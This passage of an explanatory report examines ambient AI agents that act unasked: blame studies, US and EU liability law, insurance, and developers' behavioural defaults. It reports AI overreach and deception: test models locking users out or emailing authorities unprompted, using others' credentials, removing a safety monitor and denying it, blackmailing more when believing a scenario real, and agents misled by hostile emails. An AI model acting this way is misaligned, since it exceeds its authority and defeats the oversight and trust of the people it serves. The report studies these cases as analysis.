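Even users who read a prompt may not learn what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, approves whatever code is inside that file. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't measure how risky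 automatic approval is.

### Whom people blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI system decided for itself. In each version of their story, the AI hacks bank accounts. In one, the user tells it to. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses hacking. In the third, the AI chooses both the goal and the method. More than 50 people read each version and rated blame from 0 to 100.

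| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The last version is the closest to an agent that acts unasked, yet its ratings are almost the same as the second version's. Readers seem to have cared about who chose to do something wrong, not who started the work. But the AI in the last version was seeking power, and ratings might differ for a well-meant mistake, such as accepting a meeting on an inconvenient afternoon.

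When the story included the developer, people blamed the user less but blamed the AI about as much. In the version where the user asked only for money, the developer had skipped security tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Including a company in the story can apparently reduce how much readers blame a careless user.

An AI system can't pay for damage, so *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined who bears its share of the blame instead. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of them about an AI that deleted a company's data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. One juror gave it 65% of the fault in the deletion case because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". The jurors then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, and had to divide the blame again among the victim,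 the user and the deployer.

Three jurors first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the AI was removed, one juror moved its whole share to the deployer, whose blame rose to 55%. Another raised everyone's share in proportion, to about 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, so removing the AI reduced the deployer's blame.

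In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the victim or the user. Much of this came from jurors scaling up everyone else's share, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the victim or the user gained more blame than scaling would explain in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). If compensation shrinks with the victim's share of the fault, the third juror's change from 10% to 25% would reduce the payment to someone who had lost $100,000 by a further $15,000.

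### The missing comparison

No study here compares how people use the same agent, with the same access, when they ask for each task and when events start the work. Pu and colleagues came closest, but their users were present throughout. Carro and Lagnado changed who set the goal, but their readers judged a story about somebody else.

In ambient use, an agent usually acts both unasked and unwatched, so a direct test would need to separate the two conditions. Researchers could give small-business owners a mailbox containing their ordinary work and messages from actors playing suppliers, then randomly assign the owners to four groups.

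| | Owner at the screen | Owner away |
|---|---|---|
| Owner requests each task | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| An arriving email starts each task | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All four groups would use the same model, tools and permissions for a month and receive the same emails from the actors. To measure the owners' mental models directly, the researchers would ask them each week to list what they thought the agent had read, remembered and done, then compare their answers with a record made by the software.

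The agent would also make a few deliberate mistakes, such as accepting the wrong Friday. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to check whether a user is still paying attention. The owners would agree in advance to some errors without knowing which, and only the actors would receive the faulty replies. Researchers could record how many errors each owner caught, how long it took, and whether the owner then withdrew any permissions. Owners and actors would then divide the blame for each mistake, so the results would include the supplier's view, which these studies leave out.

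A study that plants one error per person would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one group that catches 60% of the errors and another that catches 45%. Planting several errors per person would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because a careless owner is likely to miss more than one.

If the owners who were away did equally badly whether or not they had requested the work, their absence would be the main problem, and a long task that someone had typed in would need the same safeguards as an ambient one. If the owners whose agents started from emails did worse even when they were at their screens, the lack of a request would be a separate problem.

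## Who is legally responsible when nobody gave the order

About a third of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment put some of the blame on the AI itself. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to the developer, the deployer and the user of an ambient agent.

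### What AB 316 removes and what it leaves

The forbidden argument is that the AI agent was an independent cause of the harm. If a builder leaves a ladder outside a house and a burglar climbs it, the builder may be able to argue that the burglar's decision caused the loss. A company could try to make the same argument about its AI agent, because the agent also makes decisions. California legislative staff worried about this because an AI system's decisions "may not directly trace to human oversight".

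So far the worry has been mostly theoretical. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this argument, and its only example of someone trying it came from Canada. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, was thinking of AI that had "coaxed children into self-harm", according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), rather than of agents that run errands.

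AB 316 removes one defence, but it doesn't make anybody liable. Claimants still have to prove their whole case, and a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or point to the fault of another person or company. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude any evidence about the AI, and the Senate later added a clause that protects these defences.

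The most useful defence for the user of an ambient agent is probably that its action was not foreseeable. She can't argue that the agent made the decision instead of her, but she can use much the same evidence to argue that she had no way of knowing what it would do. The strength of this defence depends on what she told the agent. The operator of MJ Rathbun had told the agent to answer comments without asking, and so could hardly claim to be surprised that it answered one.

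### A bicycle sold during a night shift

Suppose a nurse in Sacramento shares a flat with a friend. In October she connects an ambient agent to her email, her calendar and her account on a second-hand marketplace, and asks it to look for a desk and for other ways to help. By March she has stopped cycling to work, which the agent infers from her calendar. One night, while she is on shift, it advertises her $900 bicycle, which she has never mentioned to it. It accepts $300 from the first person who writes, and gives him her address and a pickup time.

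Agency law covers people who act for someone else, called the *principal*. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the general principles of agency law point towards holding the people and companies behind AI agents responsible. Another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, adds that a principal may accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*.

| Rule | What a court would ask | The bicycle |
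|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Did the nurse authorise the sale, expressly or by implication? | Probably not, since she asked for a desk |
| Apparent authority | Did her words or conduct make the buyer reasonably believe in that authority? | Possibly, since the offer came from her account |
| Ratification | Did she accept the sale once she knew about it? | Only if she keeps the money |
| Vicarious liability | Did an employee do something wrong in the course of the job? | Software is not an employee |

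These rules assume that the agent is a person. If a human assistant had sold the bicycle without permission, the nurse could sue him. The buyer could sue him too, since someone who claims an authority he doesn't have must generally compensate people who relied on that claim. Software has no money and can't be a defendant, so somebody else bears the loss that a human assistant might have had to cover.

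Vicarious liability has another gap because it makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing, and software owes nobody a duty of care. On a strict reading, the program has done no wrong for the nurse to answer for. She would have to pay for a careless employee's mistakes even if she had supervised him well, but she would have to pay for a program's mistakes only if she had been careless herself in how she set it up or how long she left it alone.

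A court could avoid both problems by treating the company behind the software as the agent. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its software. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the software as the employer's agent, but the alleged agent was the company, which can pay damages.

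This may not help the nurse. An agency relationship requires the principal to control what the agent does (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026, *Designing Loyalty*), and she has almost no control over a software company. The appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated a browser agent as a tool of its user, and that view would put responsibility back on her.

### Contracts that nobody read

The U.S. E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows for software that makes contracts. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program that can start an action or respond to messages "without review or action by an individual", which fits ambient agents well. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie observes that this leaves courts to decide when an agent's action is attributable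 to that person.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, allows a program to make a contract with a person or another program even if no human on the program's side knew about the deal. Its drafters regarded such a program as a tool and expected whoever used it to answer for the results. They also foresaw programs that would act autonomously rather than just automatically, and left it to the courts to adapt the law to them.

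So the nurse can't get out of the sale just because she was at work. She has to argue that the sale wasn't attributable to her, which raises the question of authority again. The uniform act lets people undo some mistakes, but only those they make themselves while dealing with somebody else's software, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a shop's order page. It gives her no similar right when her own software makes the mistake.

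The typical electronic agent of 1999 reordered paper when an office had fewer than 50 packs left. Its owner had not seen the order but had chosen the rule that produced it. The nurse chose no rule about bicycles, so it seems a stretch to attribute the sale to her on the same grounds, though the buyer may have other grounds.

### Air Canada's chatbot

California's legislators read about the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused him a refund.

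Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, thought the argument implied that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". A BBC article that the California committee quotes wrongly attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

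The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada is narrower than its reputation suggests. Moffatt won a claim for *negligent misrepresentation*, which succeeds only if the company failed to take reasonable care. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to do so, but it never learned how the chatbot worked because the airline gave it no information on that. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never filed. A company that provided this evidence might have done better, and a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts.

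The chatbot was also an invoked assistant that answered a customer's question on the company's own website, whereas the nurse's agent wrote to a stranger through her account. But if a company is responsible for what a program says in its name, the same reasoning suggests that the nurse is responsible for what her agent says in hers.

### Who can sue whom over the bicycle

The buyer pays the $300 through the marketplace and arrives at seven in the morning. The nurse's housemate has never heard of him and refuses to let him take anything. He pushes past, the housemate falls and breaks a wrist, and the buyer leaves without the bicycle. A start-up built the agent on another company's model and deployed it.

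#### The buyer

The buyer wants his bargain. If he has a contract, the nurse owes him either the bicycle or $900, which is his $300 plus the $600 he would have gained. If he doesn't, he gets back his $300 but may get nothing for the journey.

Because the nurse never authorised the sale, the buyer has to show that the agent had apparent authority, based on her conduct and not on the agent's assurances. He would point out that she had connected the agent to an account with her name, photograph and past sales, and that he took every message to be hers. This argument is fairly strong, but it would be weaker if the advertisement had disclosed that an AI agent wrote it, or if the price had been too low to believe. A buyer on a second-hand site could take a third of the value for a lucky find, but a price of $9 should have made him suspicious.

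The nurse should return the money quickly. If she spends the $300 after learning about the sale, a court may conclude that she ratified it. Ratification generally requires knowledge, so a mention of the sale in a daily summary she never opened shouldn't be enough. But she might have to explain why she ignored reports from an agent she had chosen to rely on.

The buyer has little chance of winning a lawsuit against either company. He has no contract with them, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness towards a stranger.

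#### The nurse

If the sale stands, the nurse loses $600. Her best claim is against the deployer, the start-up, for breaking a promise. If it advertised that its agent asks before it sells anything, she can rely on contract or consumer protection law. If it promised only "proactive help", she has to show that it designed the product badly, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in such claims. Her claim against the developer is weaker, because she probably has no contract with it and it can reply that the start-up decided to leave out an approval gate.

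The terms of service will probably limit her claim. Companies often cap their liability at the fees a user has paid. If she pays $20 a month and the cap is a year's fees, she can recover at most $240 of her $600. Terms can also make users responsible for whatever their agents do, as Meta's do for Muse. An *indemnity* clause goes further and requires the user to reimburse the company when somebody else sues it.

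#### The housemate

Neither the housemate nor the buyer accepted those terms, and Frankfurt Kurnit points out that a contract can't remove the basic duties a company owes to third parties. The deployer could still pay the housemate and then seek reimbursement from the nurse under an indemnity clause, if a court would enforce one against a consumer.

The housemate has the worst injury and an obvious claim against the buyer, who pushed them. If the buyer has vanished, the housemate will seek compensation from the others. The housemate could argue that the nurse carelessly gave an agent the means to send out their shared address. She can reply that she was looking for a desk and couldn't have foreseen a stranger at the door, and many juries would probably accept that.

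That reply is harder for the deployer to make. It knows what its software can send, and Matt Robb has complained publicly that Muse gave his address to a buyer, so no company can easily call this kind of mistake unforeseeable. Violence at the door is less predictable, and the deployer would argue that the buyer's decision to push somebody was an independent cause. AB 316 doesn't prevent that argument, because the buyer is human.

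The developer resembles a component supplier. Its risk of liability would be greatest if the fault lay in the model itself, for instance if the model failed to follow the start-up's instruction never to share a home address.

Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the buyer, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the nurse, and the housemate's medical bills and lost wages come to $15,000. California law lets the housemate collect all of that money from any one of them. If the buyer has disappeared and the deployer is bankrupt, the nurse could owe the full $15,000. For pain and suffering, each would owe only a share proportional to their fault.

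### The same morning in Munich

In the European Union, the housemate may soon have an easier case against the companies. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage that defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were careful, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. Products supplied earlier stay under rules from 1985.

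OpenAI extended its dots to Europe on 2 December, a week before the change. The company might argue that dots therefore fall under the old rules, at least until an update substantially changes them. An injured user would probably answer that a dot set up in 2027 is a new product. Courts will have to decide how a rule based on when goods reach the market applies to software that changes every few weeks.

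#### What the housemate must prove

The housemate has to prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. A court considers how people can be expected to use the product, the effect of its ability to keep learning, and whether the manufacturer still controls it. An agent that gives a home address to a stranger without asking could well fail this test.

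Outsiders can't easily find out why an agent did something, so the directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once the housemate has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

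The deployer is liable as the manufacturer, and the developer may also be liable if its model made the agent defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the housemate can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. The nurse didn't manufacture anything, so a claim against her would depend on ordinary German law.

The buyer's violence would not reduce what the companies owe, because a manufacturer remains fully liable when a third party contributed to the damage. This could matter a great deal for prompt injection, because a deployer couldn't pay less by blaming the attacker if a defect in the agent let the attacker's email take control of it. A company also can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

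#### Which losses count

The directive's weakness, for ambient agents, is its short list of losses.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The housemate's broken wrist | Yes |
| Anxiety afterwards | Yes, if it is a medically recognised condition |
| A lamp broken in the struggle | Yes, unless the owner used it only for work |
| The nurse's loss on the sale | No, because nobody damaged the bicycle |
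| The disclosure of the address | Not by itself, though data protection law may apply |
| Family photos that an agent permanently deletes | Yes |
| A baker's business emails that an agent deletes | No |

Most of the mishaps described so far fall outside this list. A meeting at the wrong time, a poor price, an invented bank balance and an insulting blog post don't injure anyone physically, damage property or destroy data. Summer Yue's deleted emails would count only if they were personal and she couldn't get them back. She would also have trouble finding someone to sue, since the directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

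Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that claimants whose losses qualify will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves, so a small claim, such as one for the lamp, may now be worth making.

#### Which countries are ready

A directive works through national laws, and many governments are late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's parliament passed its law in October, before the 9 December deadline. Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

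People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If the nurse lived in Vienna and Austria missed the deadline, her housemate would have to hope that judges interpret the old law generously, or sue the Austrian state for being late.

The new national laws will also differ in some respects. In most countries, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. An AI company might well try this defence, since even developers can't fully predict what their models will do. Finland has long refused to allow it and will continue to do so.

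### Making companies pay without fault

The European Commission also proposed liability rules specifically for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new AI liability law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everybody expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook. However, that act mainly regulates companies, and fining the start-up would not compensate the nurse.

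The most far-reaching option is *strict liability*, under which the company pays for any harm its agent does, even if the product was as safe as anyone could expect. Suppose a company's agents make 100 wrongful sales a year, each costing somebody $1,000. An approval gate would prevent them all but would cost the company $150,000 a year. Under negligence law, the company can reasonably go without the gate, because the gate costs more than the $100,000 of harm it would prevent, and the victims bear that harm. Under strict liability, the company would still go without the gate but would have to pay the $100,000.

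The company that profits from the agents would pay for their mistakes, although the agents would be no safer in this example. The company would also have a reason to make them do less without being asked. If unprompted sales earn it $60,000 a year and lead to $100,000 in claims, it will stop them, even though a court would have had difficulty finding that offering them was negligent. This is probably the best argument for strict liability for ambient agents.

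Opponents can reply that users would pay higher prices and a start-up could go bankrupt after one bad month. Somebody would also have to define the harm. If the agent had sold the bicycle for its full $900 and the nurse simply missed it, a company that had to compensate her would be insuring her against regret. A rule limited to actions outside the user's permission would avoid this, but courts would again have to decide what "look for other ways to help" allowed.

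### Judging the agent as if it were a person

Another proposal keeps negligence law but applies it to the agent's conduct. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Li cites, argue that AI agents have no intentions, so responsibility belongs to the people or companies acting as their principals. A court could therefore ask how a reasonable human assistant would have behaved, and make the principal pay if the software did worse.

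This would close the gap in vicarious liability. The bicycle case is also clear under it, because no sensible assistant would sell his employer's bicycle just because she didn't ride it to work in winter, and if he did sell it, he wouldn't send a stranger to her home without telling her.

Comparing an agent with a person is harder when their abilities differ. An agent can read 2,000 emails in the time a person takes to read one, but it can't see that the bicycle in the hall is still muddy from Sunday. A court might expect the agent to remember all of those emails, or excuse it for missing the mud, or both. The court would also have to decide whether the principal is the nurse, who told the agent to help, or the start-up, which decided what "help" would mean.

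### A duty of loyalty

An agent can also do its job well but serve someone other than its user. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which uses a customer's history to recommend and buy products without disclosing how it weighs the customer's interests against Amazon's profits and advertising. They want the companies that develop and deploy such agents to owe their users a *duty of loyalty*, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

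The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and they could not steer users towards their own products in ways that seriously harmed users' interests. They would need informed consent to use the data for anything other than carrying out the user's instructions. For some high-stakes actions, such as financial ones, they would need the user's consent each time.

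If the start-up owned the marketplace and charged 10% on each sale, it would earn $30 if the nurse's bicycle sold and nothing if it stayed in the hall. A duty of loyalty would give her a complaint she otherwise lacks, but she would still need to find out about the fee, and the money she lost would hardly cover a lawyer's fee. For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues don't want to leave enforcement to private lawsuits. They would also require companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission.

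Some will object that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and finance already manage such conflicts, and would start with those sectors. The duty would also apply only within the scope of what the user delegated. That works for an agent that books a flight on request, but when an agent acts unasked, the parties often disagree about the scope itself. Nor would the duty protect the buyer or the housemate, since an agent perfectly loyal to its user might have got a better price and still sent a stranger to the flat.

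Their proposal for digital credentials might help third parties more. An agent would carry proof of who its user is, which company controls it and what it may do. If the buyer could have seen that this agent had permission to buy a desk but not to sell a bicycle, he could not reasonably have believed the sale was authorized, and he might have stayed at home. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would have a federal agency develop such credentials and have companies that provide agents register with the Federal Trade Commission. It would not require registered companies to use the credentials.

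### Who insures an agent

A judgment against a bankrupt start-up is worth little to the housemate unless the start-up had insurance. Li, an actuary, considers the legal principle settled, because agents are tools and their owners answer for them. That seems too optimistic given the nurse's case. For Li, the open problem is how to price the insurance, since insurers can't easily reconstruct what an agent did or why, and the same agent may behave differently the next time.

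Suppose a typical claim costs $15,000. If one agent in 10,000 causes such a claim each year, an insurer needs $1.50 per agent a year to cover its losses. If one in 500 does, it needs $30. Nobody has long enough records to tell which rate is closer to the real one. Insurers also count on accidents happening independently, as they mostly do with drivers, but a faulty update to one model could make a million agents go wrong at once.

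Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that let insurers exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability policies. If the start-up's policy contains one, its insurer may refuse to pay for the broken wrist. The nurse might claim on her renter's insurance, which usually covers theft, but she would struggle to argue that a sale by her own agent was theft.

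Governments could require deployers to carry insurance, as they do with drivers. That would protect the housemate even if the start-up failed, and an insurer might insist on approval gates before covering an agent. But the requirement works only if insurers will sell the policies. The European Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on how the new product liability rules are working, including whether companies can get insurance against such claims.

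## Should a model be more cautious when nobody has asked

Liability law and insurance mostly deal with harm that an agent has already done. The developer can try to prevent some harm by changing the model's *behavioral defaults*, meaning what the model does when neither the user nor the deployer has told it what to do. OpenAI publishes its defaults in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026).

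### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by the deployer's instructions, the user's, and finally a set of weaker defaults. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment, and told Fortune (2026) that it wants models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to. Ambient agents often face such situations because they act without being asked.

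| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of a task | Follow the letter and spirit of instructions, and check if the user might not endorse the request on reflection | Stay within what people have asked and authorised, reading requests neither too literally nor too liberally |
| Side effects | Treat them as real, even in what looks like a test | Hold uninstructed actions to a higher standard than instructed ones |
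| Irreversible steps | Prefer reversible ones, and ask before costly actions | Consider pausing for confirmation just before anything destructive |
| Instructions in documents | Ignore them unless someone with authority has said otherwise | Treat them as information, not orders |
| Nobody present | No separate rule | Keep working where possible, and find a way to put questions to a person |

Two of OpenAI's entries come from older texts. The preference for reversible steps appears in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026), and the rule on documents appears in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the current version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

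Neither company sets separate rules for a run that nobody requested, though Anthropic comes closest. If Claude notices that no human seems to know a process is still running, Anthropic wants it to bring the work to a close or get somebody's attention. But Anthropic warns that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, and asks Claude to look for ways around this, such as posting a question and working on something else. This advice is more useful for a long task that somebody assigned than for an email that arrives when nobody has a task in mind.

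In OpenAI's nearest example, an agent that pays bills automatically should still ask first if the payee's bank details have changed, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. OpenAI also asks its models not to save a one-off request as a lasting preference. A model that followed this would not infer from three changed meetings in August that the baker always accepts new times.

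Both companies say that the text that triggers an ambient agent has no authority, so the agent has to rely on what its user wrote earlier. The 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance advised models to assume, when it was unclear whether a user had changed the subject, that earlier messages still mattered where plausible, allowing for the time between messages. That is sensible in a conversation but hard to apply to a three-week-old instruction to keep a calendar in order. The same version required autonomous work to have a "shutdown timer" that only the user could extend. An always-on agent has no natural end, so it would have to ask the user for an extension every so often, which might usefully remind people what they had switched on.

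In October OpenAI also moved its rule on side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can. Mowshowitz regrets this, though when he consulted Claude Opus, its answer was that the move changed nothing in practice. Letting users override the rule is reasonable if the baker wants to take risks with her own calendar, but harder to defend if the side effects fall on her supplier, who has no say in her decision. OpenAI still asks its models to attend to the circumstances of everyone affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

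### Models told to take initiative

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests and risks, contains the best-known example of a model doing far more than anyone asked. Testers put the model in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and gave it access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model often locked users out of their systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. In one published transcript, it found what looked like a plan to falsify a drug trial and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

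Nobody in these tests had told the model to report anything. Anthropic thought such reporting might be right in principle, but warned that a model with incomplete or misleading information could make a serious mistake. This is a particular danger for an ambient agent, which sees only parts of its user's life. If a baker's mailbox holds two invoices for the same flour with different totals, an agent may suspect fraud because it doesn't know that she and the supplier agreed on a discount by phone.

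The testers' instruction was also realistic, because a deployer that wants a proactive product has to tell the model something similar. OpenAI, for instance, advertises that dots "find ways to help before you ask". A few words from the deployer can therefore undo a cautious default, or at least test it severely.

Anthropic has since asked Claude, in its constitution, to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now, because Anthropic doesn't trust Claude's judgment enough and mistakes could do great harm. Claude can still raise objections with the people it works for or refuse to continue.

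Later system cards have measured more ordinary kinds of overreach. OpenAI tested whether its coding models avoided destroying work that the user hadn't asked them to touch. GPT-5-Codex succeeded about two thirds of the time in 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly nine times in ten in February 2026. OpenAI had trained the later models to leave a simulated user's edits alone. But Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, reported that when the model lacked the access it needed for a task, it sometimes searched for login credentials and used them, in one case knowing that they belonged to somebody else.

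Those models are several generations old, but newer ones still have the problem. In Oh and colleagues' simulated weeks, Opus 5 went exactly as far as its user wanted only about half the time. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Training against one kind of overstepping seems to reduce it, but greater capability alone doesn't appear to stop models from overstepping.

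### Why a missing request might call for more caution

An agent acting without a request has to guess more about what its user wants. By Horvitz's threshold, an agent that is less sure should hold back, so a model that judged its own confidence correctly would need no special rule to be more cautious when nobody had asked. The argument for a stricter default is that models probably misjudge their confidence. They learned much of their behaviour from conversations in which somebody wanted something, and may act as if that were always so.

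Mistakes also last longer when nobody is watching. If the baker's agent answers 30 emails overnight based on the same misunderstanding, some recipients may have made plans around the wrong replies before she wakes up.

Strangers can also write the message that triggers an agent to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to ignore orders in emails, but an email can mislead an agent without giving it orders. "Your insurance ends at six" is a factual claim, and a useful assistant should take such claims into account. A rule against following planted instructions doesn't help if the claim is false and the agent works out for itself what to do.

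Third parties such as Scott Shambaugh never agreed to the risk, and a user can't accept it for them. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* makes a related objection to Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a conscientious professional. Professionals are given discretion partly because they have a licence to lose, whereas Claude has "no license to revoke, no liability to attach". The point about liability goes slightly too far, because the people and companies around the model can be liable, and in California they can't avoid liability by blaming the AI. But the model itself has nothing to lose, so its good conduct depends entirely on its training and the limits other people set.

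### What stricter defaults would cost

An ambient agent that never did anything unasked would hardly be worth having. OpenAI's examples of what dots can do include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, which is useful because the user hadn't noticed the rise. Anthropic also states in its constitution that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. Still, most of OpenAI's examples would work under a fairly strict default. The dot can notice the higher bill, compare prices and suggest a change without acting on anyone. Such a default causes serious losses when something has to happen soon and nobody can reach the user.

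A cautious model can also ask for permission so often that people soon approve its requests without reading them. If developers do make the model more cautious by default, they should probably first teach it to leave drafts or do nothing, and then teach it to ask.

A stronger objection is that a default is the wrong tool, because software can enforce a limit much more reliably than a model can follow one. *SpecEval (2025)* tested 16 models from six developers against their developers' published rules, with the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. When OpenAI measured how well its models followed the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100. Newer models may do better, and tests of this kind tend to use hard cases, so these figures don't mean that one everyday action in seven breaks a rule. But they are still too low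 for a limit that has to hold every time. If the baker doesn't want her agent to send money, she should remove its access to payments instead of relying on it to decline.

Software limits are coarse, though. An agent allowed to write to Marketplace buyers could still send them a home address, so the model's default behavior matters within whatever the permissions allow. OpenAI made a similar point in March when it described the Spec as covering the model and not the whole product, which also has monitoring and other layers.

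Users also have a right to delegate. Many people hire an accountant or an assistant so they don't have to think about certain things, and a company that overrode that choice for an AI agent would be treating its customers like children. The operator of MJ Rathbun was, in a way, exercising this right by telling the agent to respond without asking, but this was objectionable because other people bore the risk.

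OpenAI's system offers a reasonable way to let users delegate without letting an agent assume that they have. Implicit cues from context can override some of OpenAI's defaults, while others change only if the user explicitly says so. A default against unrequested actions could require this explicit instruction. The baker could then switch it off for supplier meetings with one sentence, but her agent couldn't infer that she had done so from the forty times she tapped "accept" in October. Even her explicit permission should probably have limits when the agent's actions affect third parties.

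### Whether a model knows that nobody is there

A default for unattended work only helps if the model can tell when it is unattended, and it often can't. OpenAI's 2025 Spec describes the "user" label on a message as covering either input from a person or "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so a timer's prompt could look just like a request from the baker. The Spec also says that a model used through OpenAI's programming interface cannot know whether there is a separate end user.

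The model can use the time or the wording of the prompt to guess whether anyone is present, but these clues are unreliable. Someone may be awake at two in the morning, and a person who typed a request at noon may have gone to lunch. A dishonest sender can also write "I'm at my desk, go ahead". The deployer's software can identify exactly what started each run, so it could attach a label giving the kind of trigger, when the user was last active and whether anyone can answer a question within ten minutes. This would take almost no effort, and strangers couldn't forge the label as long as the software kept it separate from their text.

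A subtler difficulty is that developers don't want models to behave differently when they think nobody is looking. Anthropic asks Claude to act the same whether or not someone is observing or testing it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, another Anthropic experiment from 2025, Claude Opus 4 had control of a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace it. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

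Training a model to be more careful when unwatched would teach it to keep checking whether it was being watched. It seems safer to base the default level of caution on whether somebody asked for the particular action and how soon someone could correct a mistake. A model can apply both tests the same way in a laboratory and in a bakery.

### An insurance bill at two in the morning

Suppose a teacher has an ambient agent that can read her email and pay by card. She has asked it to look for ways to help, but has never mentioned bills. At 2 a.m. an email arrives, apparently from her home insurer, saying that $180 is overdue and that her cover ends at 6 a.m. She gets up at 6:30.

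#### Never act unasked

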